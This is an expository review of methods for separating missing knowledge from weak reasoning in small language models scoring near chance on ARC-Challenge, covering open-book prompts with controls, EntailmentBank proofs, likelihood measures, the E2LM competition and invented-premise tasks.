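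Separate scoring needs one adjustment. Language models tend to repeat words they have just read, so a definition of luster makes "luster" more likely after almost any question. The correction for prior likelihood can remove much of this effect if the evaluator puts the facts *F* in the neutral prompt *u* as well:

$$\log P(a \mid F, q) - \log P(a \mid F, u)$$

If the definition makes "luster" equally more likely with and without the question, the two increases cancel out.

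### Interpreting the results

| Effect of the needed facts | Effect of the controls | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Much higher score | Unrelated facts and facts about wrong options don't help | The model lacked the facts or couldn't recall them, but can reason with them |
| Little change | Stating the answer helps a lot | The model can read the prompt but can't work out the answer, which is a capability gap |
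| Little change | Stating the answer doesn't help either | The model can't use this kind of prompt, so the test is uninformative |
| Higher score | Facts about wrong options draw the model to those options | The model chooses options that the prompt mentions |
| Higher score | Unrelated facts help about as much | Extra text helped, whatever it was about |
| Lower score | Unrelated facts also lower it | The added text distracts the model |

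A model that can't use the prompt is easy to mistake for one that can't reason. If a model fails even when the prompt states the answer, the evaluator can supply fewer facts or add a worked example that shows how to use them. The evaluator can also test reading on its own. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) treats using facts in a passage and recalling stored facts as separate abilities, with different tests for each.

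Larger models also have trouble with long prompts. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and found that they could often retrieve all the evidence from a long input and still fail a task that they could do with a short one. Four short facts add much less text, but an evaluator who pastes in whole web pages could run into this problem.

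### Where the facts come from

*Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov et al., 2018) introduced OpenBookQA, a benchmark for this kind of test. It has 5,957 four-option questions and a "book" of 1,326 elementary science facts, taken from the central facts in WorldTree. Crowd workers received one fact, thought of a second piece of common knowledge and wrote a question that combined them. One question asks which of four objects would let the most heat through, and the answer is a steel spoon. The book states that metal conducts heat, but the model has to know that steel is a metal.

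OpenBookQA's workers had to rewrite any question that a retrieval solver or a word-association solver answered correctly. The dataset may therefore share ARC-Challenge's bias towards questions where word associations are misleading.

In 2018, the best models that Mihaylov and colleagues trained without supplied facts scored about 50%. A model that received the right fact from the book for each question scored 55.8%, and 76.9% when it also received the second fact. People scored about 92%. The scores without supplied facts probably reflect little knowledge of science, because a model that saw the four options without the question scored 49.6%. It had learned from the training questions what right answers tend to look like. Evaluators should therefore also test models on the options alone.

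The supplied facts are imperfect too. In a sample of 100 questions, 21 did not need the fact from the book. One asks what clouds are like on a rainy day, and a model can answer "gray" without the supplied fact that clouds produce rain. Many of the second facts are incomplete or only loosely related to the question, so even a model that reasons perfectly might get some wrong.

For ARC itself, evaluators can use the WorldTree explanations, which draw on a collection of about 9,000 facts, according to *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021). In *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) also wrote out the steps between the facts and the answer. Their EntailmentBank dataset has a proof for each of 1,840 randomly chosen ARC questions. In one step, "an animal requires warmth for survival as the season changes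 to winter" and the fact that thick fur can keep an animal warm together imply that thick fur can be used for keeping warm as winter comes. The proofs average 3.2 steps, and half have only one or two.

The proofs let an evaluator adjust how much reasoning is left for the model by supplying only the starting facts, then adding the intermediate conclusions one at a time. If a model fails with the starting facts but succeeds once it has the first conclusion, it probably had trouble with the first step. The evaluator can also break down accuracy by the number of steps. A model that does well on one-step questions and poorly on four-step questions can use facts but has trouble chaining them.

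In both collections, the annotators knew the right answer when they chose the facts, so the facts are likely to mention the right option more often than the wrong ones, and a model could score well by matching words. EntailmentBank's standard inputs also include the question and right answer rewritten as a statement, and the evaluator has to remove that statement. Adding facts about the wrong options helps even out the mentions. Dalvi and colleagues also provide a version with 15 to 20 irrelevant sentences mixed in, although a small model may struggle with the extra reading.

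About a third of all ARC questions are in the Challenge set, so EntailmentBank should cover roughly 610 Challenge questions. Guessing on that many questions produces scores between about 21.6% and 28.4%.

### How models score with the facts supplied

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, ran an open-book test on GPQA, a set of harder science questions where guessing scores 25%. They had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, work through each question, then extracted the general facts from its reasoning and left out anything specific to the question or its answer. With these facts in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 28.1% to 43.6%. Its score without the facts would have been weak evidence that it couldn't reason about science.

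The model was also tested with facts extracted from its own reasoning, and it scored 29.1%. Adding a list of science facts to the prompt was therefore not enough to raise the score, and the model needed facts it had not come up with itself.

Small models may benefit less from being given missing facts. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, tested eight reasoning models, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They interrupted failed attempts partway through and inserted one of three things: a prompt to reconsider, such as "Wait, is that correct?"; relevant information that didn't reveal the answer; or information from an unrelated problem. They focused on points from which all eight of the model's attempts to continue had failed. The unrelated information hardly helped, the prompts to reconsider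 helped a little, and the relevant information helped much more. Larger models gained more from the relevant information than smaller ones did.

Eight failures do not prove that a model lacked knowledge, because a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts will fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time. Knowing which facts matter is also part of solving a problem, and a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did that part when it wrote the relevant information. Any open-book test, including one with EntailmentBank facts, has the same limitation. A high score shows that a model can use the right facts once someone has picked them out.

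In *NanoKnow*, Gu and colleagues concluded the opposite, that smaller models benefit more from open-book prompts. The two results are compatible because the *NanoKnow* passages contain the answer and the model only has to find it, whereas with the information Lee and colleagues supplied, the model still had to do most of the reasoning. ARC-Challenge questions usually require combining facts, so Lee and colleagues' result is probably the better guide for that benchmark.

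In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, the study closest to the models and questions discussed here, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters. They tested the models on ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and seven other benchmarks, with and without five passages retrieved from general web text. On most of the benchmarks, the passages raised the likelihood of the right answer more for smaller models but raised accuracy more for larger ones. These results can differ because a passage about minerals, for example, may make the right answer, "luster", more likely but a wrong answer, "hardness", more likely still. An evaluator who measures only the likelihood of the right answer could therefore conclude that a small model had used the facts when its choices had barely improved.

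Passages retrieved from text on which the larger models had already trained gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of new passages. An open-book gain therefore doesn't show that the training corpus lacked a fact, since a model can benefit from retrieving text it was trained on.

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reports much worse results. Four models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters received passages that contained the right answer, but they scored between 0% and 14.6% on questions they couldn't answer without help. Pandey concludes that models of this size mostly can't use what they retrieve.

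The passages are a weak point in this study because each one only had to contain the answer as a string, and they came from a sample of about 2% of Wikipedia. String matching found a passage for 75.6% of the questions, but a modern search method returned one containing the answer in its top 20 results for only 22.9%. Passages that answer a question tend to rank high, so many of those supplied probably contained the answer by coincidence. The 7-billion-parameter model declined to answer in 24% of its failures, which is sensible when the passage doesn't help.

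Pandey's results are better evidence that extra text can lower accuracy. With a passage in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered only 58.4% of the questions it had got right without one. Telling a 3-billion-parameter model that it could ignore the text made almost no difference. A small model's open-book score may therefore combine a gain from the facts with a loss from distraction, and the prompt with unrelated facts roughly indicates the size of that loss.

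### Facts that a model has stored but doesn't recall

Li and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on worked mathematics problems, which contained little science. They then tested the original and trained models on GPQA and on the facts that the trained model had used. The table shows the scores in per cent.

| Test | Original | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, with facts from its own reasoning | 29.1 | 36.2 |
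| GPQA, with facts from DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6 | 53.8 |
| Quiz on the facts | 70.9 | 68.9 |

The two models knew roughly the same number of the facts, but the one trained on mathematics was evidently better at using them. It scored 7 points higher when each model used its own facts and 10 points higher when both had the same facts from DeepSeek-R1.

It may also have been better at recalling them. In a similar comparison on MMLU-Pro, Li and colleagues gave the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the facts that its mathematics-trained version had produced, and its score rose from 59.0% with its own facts to 63.7%. Yet the original did slightly better than the mathematics-trained version in a quiz on those facts, so it had stored many of them but didn't use them until they were in the prompt.

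Asking a model about each fact directly, as in the corpus audit, can show whether it lacks the fact or fails to recall it when answering a question. If a model can say what luster is but fails the mineral question unless the definition is in the prompt, its problem is recall. In that case, training on more science text might not help much, although seeing the fact in more contexts could. Recall may be especially hard for small models under separate scoring, since they can't write down what they know before choosing.

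### Two models with the same closed-book score

Suppose models A and B each answer 600 ARC-Challenge questions for which the evaluator has the facts. The scores in this table are invented.

| Prompt | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Unrelated facts | 26.0 | 25.5 |
| Facts about wrong options | 24.5 | 24.0 |
| Needed facts | 58.0 | 29.0 |
| Answer stated | 92.0 | 88.0 |

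Both closed-book scores are consistent with random guessing. Model A gains 31.5 points when it is given the needed facts, and the controls rule out extra text and word matching as the main cause, so model A can do much of the reasoning that the questions require.

Model B gains 2.5 points, or 15 questions, when it has the facts. If 60 of its answers changed from wrong to right and 45 from right to wrong, the gain is about 1.5 standard errors (15 ÷ √105), so it could easily be luck. Model B can read the prompt, since it scores 88% when the prompt states the answer. It therefore has a capability gap on these questions.

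The earlier formula puts numbers on the difference. With every fact supplied, *c* is 1 and the score depends only on *r*, the chance of reasoning correctly:

$$r = \frac{S - 0.25}{0.75}$$

This gives 44% for model A and about 5% for model B. If each model reasons as well closed-book as open-book and each question needs four facts, model A knows about 46% of the facts and model B about 78%. Model B would then know more but reason worse. These estimates of knowledge are very rough, because a closed-book score of 26.5% is also consistent with knowing nothing. A direct quiz on the facts would be much more reliable. But the open-book scores already suggest trying more science text for model A, and worked problems or a larger model for model B.

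### A model whose missing knowledge is known

Usually nobody knows exactly what a model lacks, but in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed a known subject from the training data. They wanted to see whether this would keep freely available models from learning biology that could be misused. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, one on unfiltered data and the others on data without documents about this biology. The table gives results, in per cent, for the unfiltered model and four filtered ones.

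| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Removed biology, separate scoring | 36.3 | 24.4 to 26.8 |
| Removed biology, joint scoring | 43.0 | 34.0 to 36.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 to 44.8 |
| PIQA | 76.4 | 75.7 to 78.4 |
| HellaSwag | 55.8 | 55.4 to 55.9 |

With separate scoring, all four filtered models score within the range expected from guessing on the test's 1,076 questions, 22.4% to 27.6%. They scored near chance because of what O'Brien and colleagues had removed from their training data. The scores alone don't distinguish this from an inability to reason about biology, but the filtered models had the same design and amount of training as the unfiltered model and did about as well on general benchmarks.

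With joint scoring, the same models were clearly above chance, probably because they had found clues in the options rather than learned the biology. In the original test, always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three larger models all chose the right option for the same 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues left those 405 out of the joint test, but weaker clues may remain in the others.

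They also checked whether the filter had removed multiple-choice practice along with the biology. They trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions that had passed the filter. Both models gained about 2 points on the joint test, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the gap.

The open-book test used 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, which shows that they could read and use text about a subject they had barely seen in training. The result is weaker evidence about reasoning, because each abstract contained the answer and Claude was told to write questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract at hand. A test that supplied separate facts and left the model to combine them would give stronger evidence.

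### Further training on the missing facts

An evaluator can also train the model on the missing facts and then test it closed-book. This method shows whether the model can learn the facts and use them when they aren't in the prompt, but it can go wrong in more ways.

The training text should state each fact in many different ways, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model may memorize a single wording of a fact without being able to answer questions about the fact. For luster, the text could include a definition, a description of shiny pyrite, a conversation between a teacher and a pupil, and a museum label. Writing 100 passages of 30 tokens for each of WorldTree's roughly 9,000 facts would produce 27 million tokens, 0.3% of the number used in Kim and colleagues' shortest training runs. By the earlier estimate, training a 402-million-parameter model on these passages would cost less than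 a dollar, so the main expense would be writing and checking them.

A language model can write the passages, but it may add a conclusion that answers the exam question, such as "so you can judge luster just by looking". The evaluator has to remove such sentences. It also makes sense to mix the passages with ordinary text, so that the small model doesn't lose other abilities, and to test it again after further training, since it gradually forgets new facts.

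A model that learns little from this training may still have the capacity to learn. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens from papers in the removed subject, and the models learned little of it. But the training went through each paper only twice, in the same wording, which is a poor way to teach a model facts. LittleLearner's small gains beyond its grades suggest that procedures may be even harder to add late.

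A model's score can also rise after further training without the model having learned the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the papers with false information and trained models on the rewritten versions. They expected scores on the removed subject to fall, but the filtered models' scores often rose. They suspect that the text made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them exploit clues in the questions. A developer who saw the same gain after training on true facts might easily attribute it to those facts.

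### Telling learned facts from learned answers

To find out whether a model can reason with new facts, the evaluator needs test questions whose facts appear in the training text but whose conclusions don't. EntailmentBank's proofs make this possible:

1. Divide the questions into practice questions and test questions. A fact may appear in both groups, but the facts behind a test question should never appear together in a practice question.
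2. Train the model on the starting facts for all the questions, each in a separate passage and in varied wording.
3. If the model needs practice in combining facts, train it on the practice questions and their proofs.
4. Search all the training text for the test questions, their answers and the intermediate conclusions in their proofs, including reworded versions, and remove any matches.
5. Quiz the model on each fact in new wording, then give it the test questions closed-book and open-book.

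For example, separate passages in the training text might state that luster is the way a surface reflects light, that eyes detect reflected light, that testing hardness means scratching, and that scratching leaves a mark. A practice question could have the model combine the two facts about scratching by asking which test would leave a mark on a museum's crystal. The exam question about looking at a mineral would then be the first to require combining the facts about luster and eyes.

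If the model fails the quiz, the training did not teach it the facts, so we can't tell from the test questions whether it can reason with them. If it passes the quiz but gets the test questions right only when the facts are in the prompt, it has trouble recalling the facts. If it still gets the questions wrong with the facts in the prompt, but does better when the prompt states the answer, it has a capability gap.

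A model may also have learned to choose "luster" whenever a question mentions a mineral's properties. The evaluator can check this by changing the question so that a different option is right, such as by asking which property someone can determine only by scratching the mineral. A model that has learned the facts should then switch from "luster" to "hardness".

The false-biology result suggests training two more copies of the model. One would train on the same number of unrelated science facts, and the other on false versions of the needed facts, such as passages that define hardness as the way a surface reflects light. If all three copies improve equally, the model has probably become better at exams. If the copy trained on false facts now answers the mineral question with "hardness", it is using what it read, even though it scores zero on that question.

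## Choosing tests that can register reasoning in a small model

A developer whose small models all score near 25% on ARC-Challenge can't use accuracy on that test to tell whether a change has helped. The developer can keep the ARC questions and measure the answers differently, look for science questions that suit small models better, or write tasks that need no outside facts.

### Measuring the likelihood of the right answer

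Accuracy depends only on which option a model ranks highest. If further training raises the probability of "luster" from 2% to 5% on the mineral question, while "hardness" stays at 6%, the model has probably learned something useful, but its accuracy on this question is still zero. Other measures would register the change. In these formulas, *a*\* is the right answer to question *q*, the sum runs over all the options, and the test score is the average over all questions.

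| Measure | Formula for one question |
|---|---|
| Bits per byte | $-\log_2 P(a^* \mid q) \,/\, \mathrm{bytes}(a^*)$ |
| Total probability | $\sum_a P(a \mid q)$ |
| Share of the total | $P(a^* \mid q) \,/\, \sum_a P(a \mid q)$ |
| Margin | $P(a^* \mid q) - \max_{a \neq a^*} P(a \mid q)$ |
| Log margin | $\log P(a^* \mid q) - \max_{a \neq a^*} \log P(a \mid q)$ |

The measures can disagree about whether a model has improved, as the next table illustrates with invented probabilities. One model learns that luster is the better answer. The other only assigns higher probability to mineralogy vocabulary in general, so all four options become 2.5 times as likely.

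| | Before | Learned the answer | Learned the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Luster" | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| "Hardness" | 6% | 6% | 15% |
| "Mass" and "weight" | 1% each | 1% each | 2.5% each |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Total probability | 10% | 13% | 25% |
| Share of the total | 20% | 38% | 20% |
| Margin, in percentage points | −4 | −1 | −10 |
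| Log margin | −1.10 | −0.18 | −1.10 |

Bits per byte improves by the same amount in both cases. The share and the log margin improve only for the model that learned the answer, so they are better evidence that a model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The plain margin gets worse for the other model, although that model's relative preference for "hardness" hasn't changed.

### What small models predict about corpora

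Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, compared such measures as a way to choose a pretraining corpus. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that scored better with small models also produced the more accurate 1-billion-parameter model. Ranking 150-million-parameter models by their average accuracy on ten benchmarks predicted the better corpus for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

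With likelihood measures, much smaller models were enough to predict more than 80% of the pairs correctly on ARC and several other benchmarks. This took 0.01% of the compute used for a 1-billion-parameter model, or roughly enough to train a 10-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens. ARC-Easy was also predictable from very small models using plain accuracy, so a developer who wants to keep using accuracy can start with ARC-Easy.

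The advantage of using the probability of the right answer shrinks as the small models grow. Once the experiments used more than about a tenth of the target compute, accuracy and the measures that penalise wrong options tended to predict better.

Heineman and colleagues report 95.0% for bits per byte on ARC-Challenge, but they appear to have used that measure for both the small and large models. The figure therefore shows how well results from small models predict which corpus will lead a 1-billion-parameter model to give the right answers a higher likelihood. This is slightly different from predicting which corpus will lead it to get more answers right. On ARC-Easy, both measures scored 93.0%.

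### Why a smoother measure doesn't isolate reasoning

The likelihood of the right answer can change slightly on every question, while accuracy changes only when the right answer overtakes the best wrong one. Likelihood therefore gives the developer more signal, but it still depends on whether the model has learned terms such as "luster" and the way exams are worded.

In DataDecide, the total probability of all the answer options predicted which corpus was better at least as well as accuracy or the margin did at most small scales, even though it ignores which option is right. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may reflect how much text about the subject a model has read. It is valuable for choosing a corpus but nearly useless for judging inference.

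Their mathematics results support the same conclusion. On two benchmarks, small models' scores were little better than a coin toss at predicting which of two 1-billion-parameter models was more accurate, whether the researchers scored the small models by accuracy or likelihood. The predictions were right more than 80% of the time only when the researchers ranked the larger models by likelihood too. The larger models probably solved too few problems for a ranking by accuracy to mean much. But a higher likelihood for the right solution is not evidence that a model can find it.

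Scoring a model on a whole worked solution gets somewhat closer to measuring reasoning than scoring it on a one-word answer. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, had Llama-3.3-70B write out its reasoning for benchmark questions and measured how well small models predicted each token. The best measure was the share of tokens that were among a model's top five guesses, with common tokens counting for more. Applied to models trained with about 0.001% of the target compute, it ranked over 85% of the DataDecide pairs correctly. Benchmark accuracy required roughly 10,000 times as much compute to match this result.

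They predicted the ranking for the average over ten benchmarks, not for ARC alone, and picked the best of 80 measures after seeing the results, so the figure is probably a little high. The extra weight on common tokens also suggests that a model could do well through familiarity with the style of explanations. Patel and colleagues call these ten benchmarks "non-reasoning" tasks and say they have not shown that their method can choose a corpus for reasoning.

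Small runs can also mislead because of their learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) drew on more than 20,000 training runs and reported that small models trained at standard learning rates often produced data rankings unrelated to those from large models, or even roughly opposite to them. Much lower rates improved the rankings on nearly every measure, so a developer should check a few small-scale rankings at a much lower rate before paying for a large run.

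### A competition to find better questions

Changing the measure leaves the questions as they are, and many may be too hard for a small model to show any progress on. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi ran a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference to find science tests that work early in training. Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition*, describe the rules. Participants received models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, in a deep and a wide design for each size, with checkpoints from the first 200 billion tokens of training. The organizers scored each proposed test on three criteria:

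- **Signal quality (50%).** Scores should rise steadily during training, without jumping about from one checkpoint to the next.
- **Ranking consistency (10%).** The design that leads between 100 and 200 billion tokens should still lead at later checkpoints, up to 1 trillion.
- **Scientific compliance (40%).** A model trained on educational pages, code and mathematics should outscore one trained only on general web pages.

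The criteria were first tried on existing benchmarks. MMLU-var is MMLU with separate scoring, BBH is a collection of difficult tasks that includes logic puzzles, and MuSR consists of questions about stories that contain the clues.

| Benchmark | Total | Signal quality | Compliance | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-var | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
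| HellaSwag | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.94 |
| GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| MMLU, joint scoring | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| BBH | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| MuSR | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.71 |

The compliance criterion makes sense for a science test, but it favors tests whose scores depend on the training corpus, and that dependence makes a low ARC-Challenge score ambiguous. A test that isolated reasoning so well that both corpora produced the same score would get zero for compliance. A high total therefore shows that a test is sensitive to scientific training text, but not whether the text taught facts, methods or vocabulary.

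### What the winning teams found

TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026) presents three winning teams and reports the highest score, 0.801, for a team called Morai. Morai started from MMLU-var and replaced accuracy with the log-probability of the right answer minus the average log-probability of the wrong ones. It then measured how much the probability of each right answer rose between the first and last checkpoints, averaged over the six models, and kept the half of the questions with the largest gains.

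Most of Morai's improvement came from filtering the questions. The new measure alone scored 0.72, almost the same as the 0.717 for MMLU-var with accuracy. Compliance rose from 0.4 to 0.6. The filter tended to remove questions with long answers, so the remaining questions are not a representative sample of the originals.

This kind of filter suits a developer who wants a smooth curve, but it is a poor basis for a claim about reasoning. If a question requires an inference that none of the six models learns to make, its right answer never becomes more likely and the filter removes it. The remaining questions are ones these models could learn to answer, so a good score on them provides little evidence about the inferences they couldn't make.

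Another winning team, Noor, used the log margin and kept only questions whose log margin improved during training. Noor found that the log margin rose much more smoothly than accuracy, because it increases as the right answer gains on the strongest wrong one, even before overtaking it.

The third team, Shaikespear, found higher compliance on science and technology questions than on others, at 0.452 against 0.401 in MMLU and 0.574 against 0.447 in the harder MMLU-Pro. Models were more accurate on longer questions in MMLU but less accurate on them in MMLU-Pro. The overall score on a set of university exam questions was only 0.35, probably because many relied on symbols and context that appeared elsewhere in the exam.

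Shaikespear also tried scoring MMLU-Pro by the likelihood of the right answer, which did worse than accuracy. The total was 0.63 against 0.75, and compliance fell from 0.54 to 0.37. Unlike the measures used by Morai and Noor, this one ignored the wrong options. The result fits the example of the two models above, since a likelihood can rise just because a model gets used to the wording.

### Questions whose facts the corpus covers

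A developer can also use the search described earlier to drop ARC-Challenge questions whose facts the corpus lacks. This removes failures caused by those missing facts, though the model may still not have learned the facts the corpus contains. It also makes the test smaller and easier.

Suppose each question needs four facts, and each fact has an independent 80% chance of being in the corpus. The corpus then contains all four facts for about 41% of the questions, or 480 of the 1,172. Guessing on those 480 questions produces scores between about 21% and 29%, so a model has to score above about 29% on them to be distinguishable from a guesser.

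The covered questions are also likely to need less reasoning. If half the original questions need two facts and half need six, the same corpus fully covers 64% of the shorter ones but only 26% of the longer ones. About 71% of the covered questions would need only two facts. A model could score well on this subset because the developer had removed most of the questions with long chains of inference. Reporting scores by the number of facts needed makes this bias visible. Someone comparing two corpora should use only questions that both cover, since otherwise the models are tested on different questions.

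A further step is to keep only the questions whose facts the model can recall in a quiz. This also deals with learning gaps, but lucky guesses can let through questions whose facts the model doesn't know. Suppose each question depends on four facts, and the model knows half of all the facts and guesses among four options for the rest. It would get each quiz item right 62.5% of the time and all four facts for a question right 15.3% of the time, but it would know all four for only 6.3% of questions. About 59% of the questions that pass would therefore include at least one fact the model had guessed.

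Asking about each fact in three wordings, and requiring all three answers to be right, would cut this to about 6% if the guesses were independent. They probably aren't, because a model that associates "reflects light" with "luster" may choose "luster" every time without having learned what the word means. Putting the facts in the prompt avoids this problem, but then the test measures whether the model can use facts it has just read rather than facts it has stored.

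### Tasks that supply their own facts

A task about an invented world takes science knowledge out of the test almost completely. This is an example with four options, blue, red, green and white:

> All dax are fep. All lorp are tiv. All wug are zan. All mib are kex. Every fep is blue. Every tiv is red. Every zan is green. Every kex is white. Rolo is a lorp. What color is Rolo?

The model has to combine "all lorp are tiv" with "every tiv is red". Each color appears once, so favoring words that appear in the prompt doesn't help. The evaluator can change "lorp" to "dax", "wug" or "mib" to make each of the other colors correct, and count the item as solved only if the model gets all four versions right. A model that always picks the same color then scores zero, and one that guesses independently each time solves one item in 256 on average.

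Easier versions of the question show where the model fails. With "Rolo is red" as the last premise, the model only has to find the answer in the prompt, and with "Rolo is a tiv" it needs one reasoning step. A model that does well on both but guesses when Rolo is a lorp has trouble combining two premises. If it also fails when the prompt states the color, the test can't measure its reasoning. A program can generate thousands of such items in shuffled order. With 8,000 items, guessing produces scores between about 24% and 26%.

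A small model may handle a rare invented word like "lorp" badly even when it can make the inference. Familiar words avoid this problem but bring back associations. Given the premise that all snow is green, a model may still answer "white". The evaluator can run both versions and compare the results.

*SynthWorlds* (2025) made such comparisons systematically, using parallel worlds with matching tasks to separate reasoning from stored knowledge. It found that gaps in performance persisted even when models could retrieve or read the relevant pages. Supplying facts in the prompt therefore may not fully make up for unfamiliarity with the subject. For example, a small model might handle the definition of luster better than an equally clear definition of an invented property.

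An evaluator can also plant invented facts in the pretraining corpus, as Chang and colleagues did with their passages about Mars. The evaluator then knows exactly how often each fact appeared in training, and can test the model both on every fact and on questions whose answers appear nowhere in the corpus. For example, the corpus might state on different pages that zorbs live only in the Harl hills and that the Harl hills are always cold, and the test might ask whether zorbs need to survive the cold. Chang and colleagues found smaller gains on such combined conclusions than on the facts themselves. This approach requires a new training run, and a model may fail to combine stored facts because of poor recall as well as poor reasoning.

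### Self-contained tests can also be too hard

A small model may score near chance even on a test that supplies all the facts. MuSR had the lowest signal quality of the benchmarks Yagoubi and colleagues ranked, at 0.12, and BBH, at 0.35, was far below MMLU-var. Scores on the MATH benchmark were also noisy, although many of its problems state everything except the method. A near-chance score on these tests would be as hard to interpret as one on ARC-Challenge, because a model could fail MuSR, for example, by losing track of a long story.

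Tests for small models need short premises and a range of difficulty that starts with almost no reasoning. Scoring single-word answers by their likelihood, as the color question allows, also helps, because a model that has to write out a solution can fail through a formatting or arithmetic error. But likelihood scoring leaves no room for written steps, so a model that fails might succeed if it could use them.

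Scores on a test that needs no outside facts still depend on the training text. Arithmetic problems state all their numbers, but GPT-J-6B did much better on those with numbers common in its training text. A model trained on many logic puzzles will probably do better on the color question than one trained on none, even if the two would learn equally fast from the same text.

### Whether success carries over to science questions

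There is some reason to expect that a general skill at combining facts would help with science. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained on mathematics became better at using science facts supplied in the prompt. But it was larger than most models that score near chance on ARC-Challenge, and it already followed instructions well.

The color question also lacks much of what makes a science question difficult. It supplies every relevant fact in a fixed form, so the model doesn't have to decide which facts matter or recognise that "just by looking" rules out a scratch test. The redwood question also shows that a model may not need the inference if it has stored the conclusion. A small model could therefore fail the color question and still do well on ARC, or solve it and still score 25% on ARC.

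Researchers could measure the connection by giving three tests to each of the 1-billion-parameter models that Magnusson and colleagues released: the color questions, a quiz on science facts, and ARC questions with the needed facts in the prompt. If, among models with similar quiz scores, those that combine invented premises best also gain the most from the supplied facts, the skill probably carries over. With one model for each of the 25 corpora, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.4 to be statistically significant. The real threshold is higher because many of the corpora are variations on the same few sources.

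### Matching the test to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable test | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a corpus | Likelihood of the right answer on ARC-Challenge, with accuracy on ARC-Easy | May favor text that merely sounds like the exam |
| Comparing designs | Log margin on science questions, with short invented tasks | Needs repeated training runs, and early rankings can change |
| Claiming that a model can reason | Invented tasks with changed premises, plus open-book ARC questions | Success may not extend to longer chains or stored facts |
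| Claiming that a model can't reason | The same tests, with easier versions and practice in the format | Covers only the kinds of inference tested |

A developer choosing a corpus can mostly ignore whether an improvement comes from facts or from reasoning, as long as the larger model benefits. Likelihood measures are therefore a good choice, and they take little enough compute to try on many corpora. Adding a measure that penalises wrong options helps guard against choosing a corpus that only teaches the vocabulary. The developer should still confirm the choice by accuracy on a larger run.

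When two designs train on the same corpus, differences in coverage can't explain why one scores higher, but one may still store more facts while the other combines them better. The invented tasks and a fact quiz can separate these advantages. Early leads are not always reliable. On MMLU-var, the design ahead at 200 billion tokens stayed ahead at every later checkpoint for the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, but at only 51% of later checkpoints for the 1-billion-parameter models, possibly because the two designs were about equally good at that size.

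A claim about reasoning needs the strictest test, and a lower number of bits per byte or a smooth curve is not enough to support it. If a model solves 90% of the one-step color questions but guesses on the two-step ones, even after practice with other two-step puzzles, the evaluator can say that it failed to combine two stated premises under these conditions. If it solves the two-step questions but still scores 26% on ARC-Challenge, with or without the facts in the prompt, the evaluator can next test whether it recognises which facts a science question calls for.
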